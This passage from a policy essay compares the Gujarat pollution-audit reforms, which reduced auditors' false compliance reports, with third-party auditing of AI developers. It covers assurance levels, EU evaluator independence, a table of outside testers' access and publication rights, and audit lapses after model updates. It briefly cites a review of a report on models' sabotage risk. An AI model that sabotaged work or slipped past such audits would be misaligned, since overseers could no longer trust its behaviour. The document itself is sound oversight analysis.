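Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but when the colleges measured the same factories, 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and many of the false figures were just below the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing better auditors.

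Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. They tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

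Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The researchers also think the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without re-checks, for example, would let an auditor keep the extra money and go on inventing figures.

### From factories to AI

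The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, and I would expect it to distort reports there too.

The remedy carries over less easily. A college could repeat a pollution reading a few days later with the same instrument and compare it with a legal limit. A second laboratory could rerun the recruitment company's bias test on the same version of the product with fresh CVs. But no instrument measures whether a developer's plans for a catastrophic risk are good enough. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the re-checker on such questions, they would learn to give the conventional answer.

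The numbers of auditors and clients also differ. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in the trial, and any of them could inspect a textile factory. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Some know one developer's systems much better than another's, so assigning them at random would waste expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

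Re-checks deter cheating less when each auditor has few clients. If each report has a one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies reports on ten clients has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every re-check. With two clients, the chance is 64%. A scheme for the few largest developers would have to re-check most audits, while one for recruitment software, which has many suppliers, could re-check just a sample.

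The Gujarat method therefore suits recruitment software better than frontier models. Every supplier could pay a fee into a fund, an authority could assign the auditors, and a second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the tests. Failing an audit would still need to have consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator was known to punish them, but an employer in New York City can legally keep using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule.

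### Outside tests of frontier models

Brundage and colleagues propose that private firms regularly audit the most advanced AI developers, with public oversight. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential material and look at the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to start at the lowest level and the leading ones to reach the second soon.

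Even the lowest level roughly matches the best current practice. One of the first examples, according to the paper, is a review by the testing organisation METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most outside testers get only the same access as ordinary users. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work if governments adopted the plan. But the paper acknowledges the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. It recommends a body to supervise the auditors and an urgent search for other ways to pay them. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, but the developers will still choose their auditors.

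The EU's code of practice, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, already requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could become important while qualified evaluators are scarce.

The AI Office is deciding which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a July workshop where the Office presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators should have the right expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on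 financial and management independence, and the Office may still change its views. Developers commonly pay their testers, so who qualifies will depend heavily on how much a fee counts against an evaluator.

The scoring is for evaluators that developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded experts whom the Commission appoints. Article 92 of the EU AI Act, *Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. As in Gujarat, the party being tested then doesn't choose the tester, but the power is for particular investigations, not routine audits.

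Independence also depends on who decides what becomes public. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 record, which came partly from company surveys. The companies have since released successors to these models, and the terms may have changed.

| Developer and model | Access for outside testers | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions before release | Testers could publish after company review and possible redaction |
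| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Versions without filters or training to refuse harmful requests | Free publication of independent tests on the released model; approval needed for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outputs only, with safety filters off | The company's own experts wrote the reports and didn't name the testers |
| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without training to refuse | Testers could publish after company review and possible redaction |
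| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without training to refuse | Free publication after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI also made the final decision on which excerpts appeared in its system cards. A company can legitimately remove attack instructions from a report, but a reader can't tell whether it also removed an embarrassing result. A contract could limit redactions to security details and trade secrets, and let the tester say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction.

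### Shared mistakes, updates and secrets

When many products rely on one audit, its mistakes affect all of them. Suppose that an audit has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault in a model that 30 products use. If each supplier commissions its own audit, about three of the 30 audits will miss the fault, and any supplier whose audit finds it can warn the others. With a single shared audit, there is a 10% chance that everyone misses it. A second, independent audit would reduce that to 1%. At the prices in the earlier example, it would cost each supplier another €1,500, which seems well worth it. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because auditors who use the same public tests tend to miss the same faults.

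Customers can catch some shared mistakes by checking for themselves, and the rules differ on whether they should. European banks are not allowed to rely only on certificates for critical services. Draft rules that FedRAMP (2026) released in May would stop American agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the head of the agency, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need. This would protect suppliers from dozens of different questionnaires, but it would also make the original assessment much more important. Singapore's banks take a middle course, according to the submission to the EBA that discusses pooled audits. They accept one common report on a supplier but also need continuing assurance about the controls specific to their own arrangement with it.

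Updates are a bigger problem for audits of AI models than for audits of data centres. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as management at long intervals, return after a major release or incident, and use automatic tests for whatever changes often. For the recruitment company, a new model version could trigger the paired CV test, and the certificate would be suspended if the gap between men and women exceeded a set limit. An audit that takes most of a year, like the banks' inspection of Amazon, could still assess the developer's security, but it would be too slow to assess a model's behaviour, because customers may have stopped using that model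 by the time the report is ready.

Deeper audits require access to secrets. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for giving outside assessors secure access to more than a model's outputs. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive files to a few auditors on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise material that the auditors may not read. The trusted third party that Schnurr proposes could pass on the conclusions without the evidence. These arrangements reduce the risk of leaks, but a developer could use them to steer auditors away from a problem. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor asked for and didn't receive, on the same page as the conclusion, so that customers see it.
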